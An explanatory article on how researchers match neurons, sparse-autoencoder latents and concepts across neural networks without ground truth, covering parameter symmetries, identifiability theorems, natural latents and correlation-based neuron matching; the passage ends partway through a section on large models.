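# Matching features and concepts between neural networks when there is no answer key

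## What it means to match features, and why there is no answer key

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. Each number in the new list is the activation of one neuron, or unit, for that input. A layer of 4,000 neurons therefore turns every input into a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, called the layer's representation space. To find out what a network has learned, researchers search this space for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French". They usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space, so that an input with more of the property lies further along that direction. A single neuron corresponds to the direction along one axis.

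Matching features means claiming that a neuron, direction or concept in one system corresponds to one in another. The other system may be a second network, the same network after more training, or the concepts people use. Researchers have many ways to produce these matches but no list of correct matches to check them against. Part of the difficulty appears even in a network with two hidden neurons.

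### Two neurons, swapped and rotated

Suppose a tiny network scores sentences. It takes the number of French words, F, and the number of digits, D, and outputs 2F + D. It has one hidden layer of two neurons, with no nonlinearity. Here are four ways to build this network, with the hidden layer's activations for a sentence with 10 French words and 5 digits.

| Network | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output weights | Activations | Output |
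|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | F | D | 2 and 1 | (10, 5) | 25 |
| B (swapped) | D | F | 1 and 2 | (5, 10) | 25 |
| C (rotated) | 0.6F − 0.8D | 0.8F + 0.6D | 0.4 and 2.2 | (2, 11) | 25 |
| D (stretched) | 2F | D | 1 and 1 | (20, 5) | 25 |

The four networks give the same output for every possible sentence, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. Pairing the neurons of A and B by position would match a neuron that counts French words with one that counts digits. C has no French neuron, because both of its neurons respond to both counts. It still has a French direction, because one more French word always moves the activations by (0.6, 0.8).

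The weights on either side of any linear hidden layer can change without changing the network's outputs. Let W₁ be the weights into the layer and W₂ the weights out of it. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that if W₁ is multiplied by any invertible matrix g and W₂ by its inverse, the product (W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁) is still W₂W₁. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concludes that a single neuron in such a network could represent any feature while the outputs stayed the same.

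Most layers do have a nonlinearity, and it matters that it acts on each neuron separately. The common ReLU function, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Suppose the hidden layers of A and C both use it. For a sentence with no French words and 5 digits, A has activations (0, 5) and still outputs 5. C has (−4, 3), which ReLU turns into (0, 3), and the output becomes 6.6, so the rotation now changes the output. Swapping still doesn't, since ReLU treats every neuron alike, and neither does stretching, since the ReLU of a doubled number is double the ReLU of the original.

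The nonlinearity determines which matrices one can apply before it and undo after it. For ReLU, these are only reorderings combined with positive rescalings, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023). *Relative Representations* (2024) gives a similar answer for GELU and sigmoid, where the matrix is a reordering times a rescaling. With tanh, Zhao and colleagues note, one can also flip a neuron's sign. An elementwise nonlinearity thus rules out general rotations, which gives the neuron axes a special status that they lack in a linear layer. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) directly examined whether that status justifies analysing a network neuron by neuron.

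This restriction offers limited help because it does not apply to some parts of a modern network. Zhao and colleagues show this for the attention mechanism of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The "query" weights there can be multiplied by any invertible matrix without changing the result, as long as the "key" weights are adjusted to cancel it. Some ReLU networks also have symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling, and the results in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) suggest that these are more likely in deeper networks.

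Spare neurons add more freedom. One can duplicate a neuron and split its outgoing weight between the copies, or add a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero. Neither change affects the output, but both alter the layer's activations. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, measured how large this effect can be in small ReLU networks that solve XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on). For each network, they tabulated the similarity between its responses to every pair of inputs. These tables could be nearly uncorrelated for networks that compute exactly the same function, and highly correlated for networks that compute different functions. Under certain conditions, a theorem fixes a representation up to an invertible linear map, but A, B, C and D all differ by such maps.

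### More features than neurons

Neurons that respond to several unrelated properties, like those of network C, are called polysemantic. Rotation can cause this, and so can superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, distinguish the two by looking at directions instead of neurons. After a rotation, the feature directions are still at right angles to each other, and reversing the rotation loses no information. In superposition, there are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles, so some of them overlap, and reading one feature picks up traces of others.

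Overlap is tolerable when few features are present at once. Suppose three feature directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. If one feature is on with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU removes the two false ones. But if all three features are on equally, they cancel to zero, and no decoder could distinguish this from no features being present.

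If features outnumber neurons, a list of neurons cannot be a list of features. The standard tool for finding a longer list is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. For an activation vector h, a basic SAE computes

z = ReLU(Uh + b),  ĥ = Dz + c,  with loss ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

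The encoder (U and b) turns h into a much longer list of activations, z, most of which are zero. The decoder (D and c) uses z to rebuild an approximation of h, called ĥ. Each column of D is a direction, and z gives the amount of each to add. The loss, which *Latent Terms* (2026) writes in the same form, is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the total size of the activations in z. The second term pushes most activations to zero. Many later designs drop it and keep only the largest few activations.

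Each component an SAE learns, with its activation and decoder direction, is called a latent, and the full set of latents is the SAE's dictionary. Each latent is a candidate feature. Researchers choose the number of latents, so we can infer little from it about how many features exist. Shi and colleagues report that about 12 million of the 34 million latents in a 2024 dictionary for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet were ever active. Two SAEs with different random starting points can also learn different latents from the same activations, so the dictionary is not a fixed property of the network.

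### Two problems, and what each lacks

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the model and for a property of the input. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* separates the two meanings with a distinction from philosophy. The vehicle is the part of the network that does the representing, such as a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as fur or a dog's head. Matching one network to another means pairing their vehicles, in the hope that paired vehicles carry the same content, while matching a network to human concepts means assigning content to its vehicles.

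For the network-to-network problem, an answer key would be a list of each network's true features. Nobody has such a list, because the features arose in training. Researchers have a key only when they create the data themselves. In one such test, which Shi and colleagues review, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on them. Two SAE designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a latent pointing close to them (a cosine above 0.8). A different design recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions under the same constant rate of feature activity. Researchers can't count recovered features this way in a real network, and this test indicates that they can't rely on decent reconstruction instead.

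Human labels don't provide an answer key for the other problem, because they are one system's concepts too. English has one basic word for blue where Russian has two, and neither language is a standard for what an image network should separate. The problem remains even when people can define their concepts exactly. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) tested SAEs on a network trained on chess games, using properties of the board and of strategy as the reference. For 6 of 15 strategy concepts, even linear probes (classifiers that researchers fit to a network's activations, with the labels supplied) fell short of a high accuracy threshold, and the SAEs did worst on those same concepts. A missing match there may mean that the network never represented the concept well. The list of concepts can also leave out features that the network has but chess players do not name.

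Much practical work depends on such matches. As Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) point out in *SharedSAE*, researchers typically train an SAE and describe its latents from scratch for every model. A sound match would let them reuse the descriptions across models. To find what fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) changed in a model, researchers need to know which features are the same before and after. They also can't trust a label without knowing that it fits the latent better than it would fit something arbitrary.

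That last condition is hard to meet. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed annotators the sentences that scored highest along individual neurons of BERT, an early language model, and along random directions in the same space. Shi and colleagues report that annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons and 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, against 14 per cent for random groups of sentences. The patterns were real, but they gave no reason to prefer neurons to random directions.

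### Four choices

Without an answer key, what counts as a match depends on the method used to find it. Every method requires choosing which units to compare, what evidence to use, which maps to allow between the two systems, and how to score the result. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) proposed a similar breakdown for comparisons among brains, people and machines, separating the data, the systems, the measurements and the alignment function.

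The units being matched can be neurons, latents, groups of latents or whole representation spaces. Suppose one SAE has a latent for French text, and another SAE has one latent for French questions and one for other French sentences, each with half the original's energy (its mean squared activation). *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the similarity between the original and each half, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how far two latents are active together. Here the similarity is √½, or about 0.71. A method that pairs latents one to one and requires a similarity of at least 0.8 would find no counterpart for the French latent, while a method that allows groups would find that the two halves together match it completely.

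Evidence that two features match can come from their decoder directions, their activations on paired inputs (the same examples shown to both systems), their effects on the output, or explanations of them in words. These can disagree completely. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions but never be active together, or have perfectly synchronized activations but perpendicular directions, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly. Perpendicular directions can also have the same effect on the output if later layers process them the same way. Decoder directions can be compared directly only when both SAEs read the same layer of the same model. Directions from two different models live in different spaces, so comparing them requires a map from one space to the other.

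Whether two networks match depends on which maps the method allows. If it allows only reorderings, network A matches B but not C or D. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) contrasts orthogonal Procrustes analysis with linear regression. Procrustes analysis allows rotations, so A also matches C, while regression allows any linear map, so A matches D as well. None of these choices is neutral. According to *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026), the choice reflects assumptions about which transformations preserve meaningful content. For network D, for instance, one must decide whether the doubled scale of the French count is arbitrary or part of what the network represents.

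Some methods compare systems without fitting a map between them. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares vision networks with human brain scans, recordings from macaques and people's judgments of similarity. The units of these systems do not correspond to one another at all, so the study computes how different each system's responses are for every pair of images, then checks whether two systems rank the pairs in the same order. This compares whole spaces without matching individual neurons to voxels.

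The last decision is how to score agreement, which includes what quantity to report, how much disagreement to tolerate, and what value to expect by chance. The usual way to estimate the chance value, or null baseline, is to shuffle the pairs of inputs and compute the score again. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) treat these decisions as part of the definition of agreement, and argue that four recent studies reached competing conclusions about the same pretrained models because they made them differently. In one of their examples, a nonlinear function changes every distance in a representation space but keeps the distances in order. Each input keeps the same nearest neighbours, so a score based on neighbours still shows full agreement between the original and changed spaces, while a score that depends on the sizes of the distances can fall.

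## When two learners must share a representation

Networks A, B, C and D gave the same outputs, and an invertible linear map turns any of their hidden layers into any other. For most classifiers and language models, if two models give the same outputs, then under mild conditions an invertible linear map must connect their last-layer representations. Such results are about identifiability, the extent to which a model's outputs determine its internal representation. Other researchers study when two learners must share a single concept, whatever kind of system each of them is. Guarantees of both kinds have been proved, but they can fail when the two learners agree only approximately.

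### Why equal outputs force a linear map

A language model turns a context x into a vector f(x), called the embedding. It also has a vector g(y), the unembedding, for each token y (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the token's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Many image classifiers have the same form, with class labels in place of tokens. The function f can contain any number of layers of any design, but f(x) itself is only the last representation before the output.

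Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the sum. Pick any token y₀ as a reference point and write g₀(y) for g(y) − g(y₀). Then

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·g₀(y).

Each of these log-odds measures the embedding along one direction. If the embedding has M dimensions and M of the directions are linearly independent, these measurements determine the embedding, just as M independent linear equations determine M unknowns.

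Now take a second model, with f′ and g′, that gives the same probabilities for every input. Its log-odds are the same too. Let the columns of L be M independent vectors g₀(y), and let L′ hold the second model's vectors for the same tokens. Then L⊤f(x) = L′⊤f′(x), and because L is invertible,

f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (L⊤)⁻¹L′⊤.

The vectors g₀(y) change by the inverse transpose of A, which keeps every dot product the same.

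Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "le" and "7", and log-odds are measured relative to "the". In one model the vectors for "le" and "7" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the embedding is the pair of log-odds. A context with log-odds 2 and 1 has the embedding (2, 1). In another model the two vectors are (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the only embedding that gives the same log-odds is (1, 0). For any log-odds u and v, the second model's embedding has to be (u/2, v − u/2), which is a fixed linear function of the first model's embedding, (u, v).

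The proof relies on what Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021) call the diversity condition. The vectors g₀(y) and the embeddings must each span all M dimensions, which makes A invertible. The condition requires more than M labels. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, point out that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, so language models should meet the condition easily.

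The map A relates the two spaces as wholes, but it doesn't identify features within them. Any linear probe carries over from one model to the other, since w·f(x) equals (A⊤w)·f′(x). Any sparse code also carries over. If a dictionary rebuilds f(x) as a sum of a few directions, applying A⁻¹ to each direction gives a dictionary that rebuilds f′(x) with the same activations. But a random direction carries over as well as the French direction does, so the theorem doesn't show that either is a feature. The map can also change lengths and angles, so two directions at right angles in one model may be nearly parallel in the other. Because an SAE's loss depends on squared distances, an SAE trained on the other model may learn different latents.

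### Models of different sizes

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to models that fail the diversity condition and to pairs of models whose embeddings differ in dimension, such as 1,000 and 2,000, which no invertible matrix can connect. In a model with three-dimensional embeddings where the vectors g₀(y) all lie in a horizontal plane, the height of f(x) never enters a dot product, so it could be any function of the input without changing a single probability. Marconato and colleagues remove such components by projection and call the dimension of what is left the model's effective complexity. They prove that two models have the same output distribution exactly when invertible linear maps connect the remaining parts of their embeddings and unembeddings in a way that preserves the dot products. Models with the same output distribution therefore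 have the same effective complexity, even if their embeddings differ in dimension.

Equivalent models must therefore share some linear properties. For example, a linear probe on the embedding of a text alone might recover how likely a model is to answer "yes" when the text is followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" If this relation is confined to the non-idle parts of the space, either all models with the same output distribution allow such a probe or none do.

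Equivalent models are less certain to share other properties. Researchers have often observed that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest", but equivalent models need to preserve this only within the non-idle part. In principle, large distortions elsewhere could hide the parallel in a plot of the whole space, yet such plots often show it clearly. Marconato and colleagues infer that something outside the theorem, perhaps the architecture or the training algorithm, favours models with less distortion among those that would give the same outputs.

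Real models also don't meet all of the theorem's assumptions. It covers only models with the same vocabulary. Two models trained on the same data will have the same distribution only if both fit the data perfectly, and a softmax model can't do that if some sequences never occur, because it gives every sequence a probability above zero. Nielsen and colleagues add that earlier layers, which much interpretability research studies, would first need their own identifiability results, which they describe as an open problem.

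### Models that nearly agree

Independently trained models almost never have identical output distributions, so the theorem is useful in practice only if similar distributions imply similar embeddings. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two distributions are, is the average of log p(y | x) − log p′(y | x) over inputs and over labels drawn from the first model. Standard training minimises a loss equal to the KL divergence between the data and the model, plus a constant. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while their embeddings remain far from any linear relation.

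The construction permutes the unembeddings and then lengthens them, and it works with four labels in two dimensions. Suppose a classifier's unembeddings all have length ρ and point east for "cat", north for "dog", west for "truck" and south for "ship". The classifier embeds every image as a unit vector in the direction of its label. For a picture of a cat, the logits are ρ for "cat", 0 for "dog" and "ship", and −ρ for "truck". A second classifier is the same except that it swaps cats and dogs in both the unembeddings and the embeddings. For the same picture, its logits are ρ for "cat", 0 for "dog" and "truck", and −ρ for "ship".

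Both classifiers pick the same label for every image, and the probability they give it rises with ρ. At ρ = 3, each gives the right label a probability of 0.91, and the KL divergence between them is 0.13. At ρ = 10, the probability is 0.9999 and the divergence is below 0.0005. The embeddings do not move as ρ increases, and no linear map turns one set into the other. The map would have to send east to north and leave west where it is, but a linear map that sends east to north must send west to south.

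The KL divergence misses this because it weights each discrepancy by the label's probability. For a picture of a cat, the two classifiers disagree strongly about whether "truck" or "ship" is the more likely label, but at ρ = 10 both give each of these labels a probability of at most 0.0001.

Only some features remain linearly separable after the exchange. Cats and dogs lie north-east of trucks and ships in both classifiers, so a linear probe for animals transfers perfectly. Another linear probe separates cats and ships from dogs and trucks in the first classifier. No straight line separates those two groups in the second, because cats and ships lie at opposite ends of one axis and dogs and trucks lie at opposite ends of the other.

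Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measures this kind of partial agreement. It finds the linear combination of each representation's coordinates that correlates most strongly with one from the other, then looks for further pairs uncorrelated with those already found. The mean correlation is 1 when an invertible linear map connects the two representations. For the cat and dog example it is 0.5. In the case Nielsen and colleagues simulated, the mean correlation never exceeded 0.001, while the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 at ρ = 3 to 0.0001 at ρ = 18.

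Permuted clusters also appeared in image classifiers trained with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In one run the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This shows that equally good models can arrange their classes differently. The KL divergence between these two models was about 1.1, so they don't show that this can happen when the divergence is tiny. Two dimensions may also exaggerate the effect, because each cluster in a ring of ten has only two neighbours.

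Nielsen and colleagues then constructed a distance between distributions, the log-likelihood variance distance, that does constrain the embeddings. It rescales each model's log-odds to a standard spread and measures how much the gap between the models varies across inputs and labels, counting unlikely labels as much as likely ones. If the distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the embeddings is at most 2Mε, where M is again the number of dimensions. A bound of 1 or more is uninformative, so ε has to be below 0.25 for two dimensions and below about 0.0007 for 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2. The two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart, so the bound didn't limit how dissimilar their embeddings could be.

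An experiment on synthetic data was more encouraging. The researchers trained twenty networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 neurons per layer, to classify points in a plane by their angle. As width increased, the networks' output distributions became closer under the new distance, and their representations became more alike. The theorem doesn't explain why, but the result suggests that larger networks may avoid the worst cases.

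A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler measure, the root-mean-square distance between two models' logit vectors. In the cat and dog example, this distance is √2 times ρ, so it grows as the KL divergence shrinks. The paper proves that a small logit distance guarantees a high mean canonical correlation, as long as the logits vary enough in every dimension. A small distance also guarantees that a concept a linear probe can read from one model is nearly readable from the other.

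They found that a small KL divergence can give the same assurance only if no probability falls below some floor τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be no higher than 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million, which is too large for any realistic KL divergence to offset.

This matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs, usually by minimising KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues trained some students this way on CIFAR-100 and trained others to match the teacher's logits. The accuracies were similar, at 48 and 49 per cent, but the mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.515 for the KL students and about 0.76 for the logit-matching students.

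The gap was wider on a set of generated bird pictures, each with a known attribute such as crest colour. The KL students classified the birds at least as well as the teacher, but linear probes on their embeddings identified the attribute only slightly more often than chance. For one type of logit-trained student, probe accuracy was within 17 percentage points of the teacher's. The choice of loss may not explain the whole difference, because the logit-trained students were also closer to the teacher in KL divergence on these pictures and may have learned to copy it better.

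### Concepts that two agents must share

Identifiability arguments use the outputs of two models to derive a map between their whole representation spaces. The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by John Wentworth, instead starts from the world and concerns individual concepts. It holds that many human concepts reflect structure in the environment that a wide variety of minds would also come to use. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* illustrates this with a mixture of tulips and sunflowers, which almost anyone would recognise as two kinds of thing, even without knowing much botany.

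*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concept must be translatable into another's. The paper uses "latent" in the statistical sense of an unobserved variable that an agent introduces to explain its observations, not in the sense of an SAE latent.

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. They agree on how likely every combination of values is, but they may explain the connection between X₁ and X₂ with different latent variables. Two properties of such a variable matter:

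- **Mediation:** given the variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so it accounts for everything that one reveals about the other.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out the variable, and so is X₂ alone.

Let X₁ and X₂ be two pages from the same book. The book's language is redundant, because either page reveals it, but it does not mediate, because the pages also share characters and a style. The full text of the first page mediates trivially, because someone who knows it can learn nothing more about the second page from the first. But it isn't redundant, because the second page doesn't determine it.

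A natural latent has both properties. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable region of the gas is enough to determine the temperature almost exactly, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated regions are roughly independent.

The main theorem is that any variable that mediates determines any variable that is redundant. The proof is short when both properties hold exactly. Suppose Bob's variable mediates and Alice's is redundant, and fix the value of Bob's. X₁ and X₂ are then independent. Alice can work out her variable from either one, so her two answers are independent, but they also always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if they are constant. Alice's variable therefore has a single value for each value of Bob's, which makes it a function of Bob's.

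If Alice uses a natural latent, she can therefore be sure that it is a function of whatever mediating variable Bob has chosen. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each is a function of the other, so the two are the same up to relabelling.

Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable, since it mediates trivially, and then Alice's variable must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

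The same choice shows how weak the guarantee can be. If Bob's variable is X₁, Alice's concept is a function of it only in the sense that someone could compute the concept from the raw data. Bob need not have separated the concept from anything else in that data. If a network's activations mediate between two parts of the world, the theorem implies that some function of the activations gives the human concept, but that function could be far more complicated than a projection onto a direction.

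### Two runs of coin flips

Real observations are noisy, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version that allows for errors, measured in bits. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains after seeing only one observation. The mediation error is the information that X₁ still gives about X₂ once Bob's variable is known. Once Bob's variable is known, the uncertainty about Alice's is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

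Suppose someone flips a biased coin in two runs of 1,000 flips each, and every bias is equally likely beforehand. Bob explains the two runs by the coin's bias. Alice only notes whether the first run had more heads or more tails. Bob's variable mediates exactly between the runs, because the flips are independent given the bias. Alice's is nearly redundant across them, because the second run almost always has the same majority as the first.

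Wentworth and Lorell calculate a redundancy error of 0.058 bits. Most of it comes from the roughly 6 per cent of coins whose bias is within 0.03 of one half, for which the majority in the first run remains hard to guess. The theorem then limits the uncertainty about Alice's variable, given Bob's, to about 0.12 bits. They note that a more careful version of the proof halves this limit.

Alice's majority isn't a natural latent, though, because it leaves too much unexplained. If the first run had 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and "more heads" doesn't capture that. The exact bias has the opposite problem. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) uses a biased die to show that a second run adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however long the runs are. The second run doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate and so adds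 half a bit.

Alice could compromise by sorting coins into ten equal bands of bias. With runs of 1,000 flips, a single run would leave about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about a coin's band, mostly for coins whose bias is close to a boundary between bands. The band would leave unexplained about one bit of the information the two runs share, because a run's position within its band still helps to predict the other run. Narrower bands would explain more of the shared information but be harder to identify from a single run.

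### How often the conditions hold

Exact natural latents are very rare. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) demonstrates this with a fair coin toss, X₁, and a copy of it, X₂. The shared result is an exact natural latent. If a fresh toss replaces the copy 1 per cent of the time, the two variables still share 0.955 bits of information. But every combination of heads and tails is now possible, so a function of X₁ and a function of X₂ are certain to agree only if both are the same constant.

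The post identifies three quantities that must be equal for an exact natural latent to exist: the information both observers can extract and be certain to agree on, the information the variables share, and the least information a mediating variable must carry. For a copy that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, they are 0, 0.531 and 0.873 bits. They also differ for any two jointly Gaussian variables that are correlated, but not perfectly.

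Approximate natural latents are easier to find, and *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* calculates how good they can be for Gaussian variables. If the mediation error is zero, the redundancy error on each side approaches half a bit as the correlation approaches 1, and drops to zero only when the two variables are identical. If Alice accepts some of each error, she can keep both to about a fifth of a bit at best when the variables are almost perfectly correlated. These errors are small compared with the information the variables share, which grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. When the correlation is weaker, explaining all of the connection between the variables can introduce an error larger than the information they share.

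Disagreement about the observations causes a bigger problem. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) describes a channel that takes in a million random bits and puts out a million. Alice is almost sure the output copies the input, so her natural latent is the whole million-bit message. Bob is almost sure the output is unrelated noise, so his is empty. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, but their natural latents differ by a million bits.

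As in the cat and dog example, the KL divergence is small despite a large difference, because the probabilities involved are very small. One reader of the post replied that this might be reasonable, since a single decisive experiment can also give researchers a new set of concepts while conveying very little data. Wentworth and Lorell found a way to construct natural latents that limits this problem, but the limit loosens as the number of observed variables grows. In the forum discussion of *Natural Latents* the following year, Wentworth acknowledged that the theorem was still not robust when agreement is only approximate.

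The theory also has a looser definition, in which each of the two observations must add no information about the variable once the other is known, but the observations need not determine its value. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, published by Wentworth and Lorell in 2025, gave a proof that whenever an approximate natural latent of the looser kind exists, one of the strict kind does too. One step was invalid, and they posted a new proof in August 2026. The result matters for experiments because the looser kind is easier to detect, by looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two.

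Direct evidence from trained networks is still scarce. Wentworth and Lorell point to human-interpretable structure in networks, the success of merging models, and research suggesting that different models converge on similar representations. These findings fit the natural abstraction hypothesis but don't measure mediation or redundancy. Current models also learn from much the same human-made text and images, which could make them similar even if other minds in the same world would use different concepts.

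The Gaussian results do lead to a testable prediction. According to the introduction to that series of posts, as two observers' views overlap less, the concept they share should lose whole components one at a time instead of gradually blurring. The series' author suggests looking for these sudden losses in the representations that neural networks learn.

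## Matching neurons and latents one by one on shared inputs

To match individual units in trained networks, researchers usually show both networks the same inputs and look for units that respond similarly. This differs from identifiability theorems, which relate whole representation spaces, and from natural latents, which are idealised concepts.

### From similarities to partners

The researchers run both networks on a large set of paired inputs and record each unit's activation on every input. They then compute the similarity between every unit in one network and every unit in the other, and use these similarities to match units across the networks.

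The usual similarity measure for neurons is Pearson correlation, which subtracts each neuron's mean activation and divides by its standard deviation, so it ignores scale. Among the two-neuron networks that count French words and digits, it matches A's neurons perfectly with those of B (swapped) and D (stretched), but does worse with C (rotated). If the two counts are uncorrelated and have equal variance, A's French neuron has correlations of 0.6 and 0.8 with C's two neurons, and its digit neuron has correlations of −0.8 and 0.6.

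Matching units is harder than it looks. Suppose a left network has units L1 to L3 and a right network has units R1 to R3, with these correlations:

| | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| L2 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| L3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Nearest-partner matching gives each left unit its most similar right unit, so L1 and L2 both get R1, L3 gets R3, and R2 is left out. One-to-one matching uses each right unit at most once and maximizes the total similarity. Taking the largest similarity first would pair L1 with R1 and leave L2 with R2, for a total of 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.7. Pairing L1 with R2 and L2 with R1 instead raises the total to 0.8 + 0.85 + 0.6 = 2.25, because L1's similarity drops by only 0.1 while L2's rises from 0.2 to 0.85.

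Three units allow only six one-to-one assignments, but 96 units allow about 10¹⁵⁰. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. It gives each row and each column a number, chosen so that no similarity exceeds the sum of its row's and column's numbers. In this table, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.6 work for the rows, and 0.1, 0 and 0 for the columns. A one-to-one assignment uses every row and column exactly once, so its total similarity can't exceed the sum of all six numbers, which is 2.25. An assignment that reaches 2.25 must therefore be the best. The algorithm adjusts the numbers and the assignment until the assignment's total equals the sum of the numbers.

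A stricter rule keeps only mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each unit is the other's best partner. In this example, it matches L1 with R1 and L3 with R3, and leaves L2 and R2 unmatched. The Hungarian algorithm matches L1 with R2 instead, using the same correlations.

All these rules pair units even when the networks are unrelated. The Hungarian algorithm pairs every unit in two layers of equal size, however poorly the units match. Mutual matching always keeps at least one pair, because the highest similarity in the table is the best in both its row and its column. The number of pairs therefore means little without a minimum similarity or a null baseline.

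### Neurons that recur across networks

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared nearest-partner and one-to-one matching on four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points and were each about 59 per cent accurate. In the first layer, some units had a near-perfect counterpart in another network, while the worst-matched units correlated at only about 0.3 with their closest counterpart. The share of units with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 was 17 per cent in the first layer, 92 per cent in the fourth and 75 per cent in the fifth.

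For well-matched units, the two rules usually chose the same partner. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggested that two networks might use different numbers of units for the same function, such as six filters for faces in one and five in the other. One-to-one matching would pair five of the six sensibly and match the sixth to an almost unrelated filter.

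To look for such groups, they predicted each unit's activation from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty for using many of them. In the first two layers, an average of 4.7 and 2.5 units were enough to predict a unit fairly well. In deeper layers, weighted sums predicted poorly even without the penalty. The networks may have learned different things in those layers, or the relation between them may not be linear.

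*Convergent Learning* compared only corresponding layers of networks with the same design. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) dropped both restrictions and looked for matching units across eight vision models, including classifiers and image generators. A generator produced 1,600 images, which the other models processed. Each unit's activations on an image form a map of where it responds. The researchers resized these maps to a common grid and correlated them over all images and positions. They kept pairs in which each unit was among the other's five nearest neighbours by correlation, and used the generator's units to link matches across several models.

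The search typically found about 50 shared concepts, including object parts, contours and skin tones. It needed no human labels, but people still had to work out what each match represented. The researchers also used the generator for this, optimising images to reproduce a chosen unit's activation map. The resulting images showed that one unit responded to the colour red and not to hats.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, correlated every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models with different seeds on 100 million tokens of text. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons consistently had a counterpart that was active on the same inputs. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, and some had recognisable functions, such as switching off attention heads or changing the model's uncertainty about the next token. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025)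 found that such neurons appear early in training and mostly stay universal, especially in later layers. It also found that removing them alters the model's predictions far more than removing all the others.

### More matches, but a smaller share

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the search to models from different families with up to 30 billion parameters. These models split text into different tokens, so their activations don't line up. The researchers kept only the token boundaries that both tokenizers share and averaged each neuron's activations over the spans between them. If one tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness" and the other splits it into "unhapp" and "iness", the whole word becomes one span.

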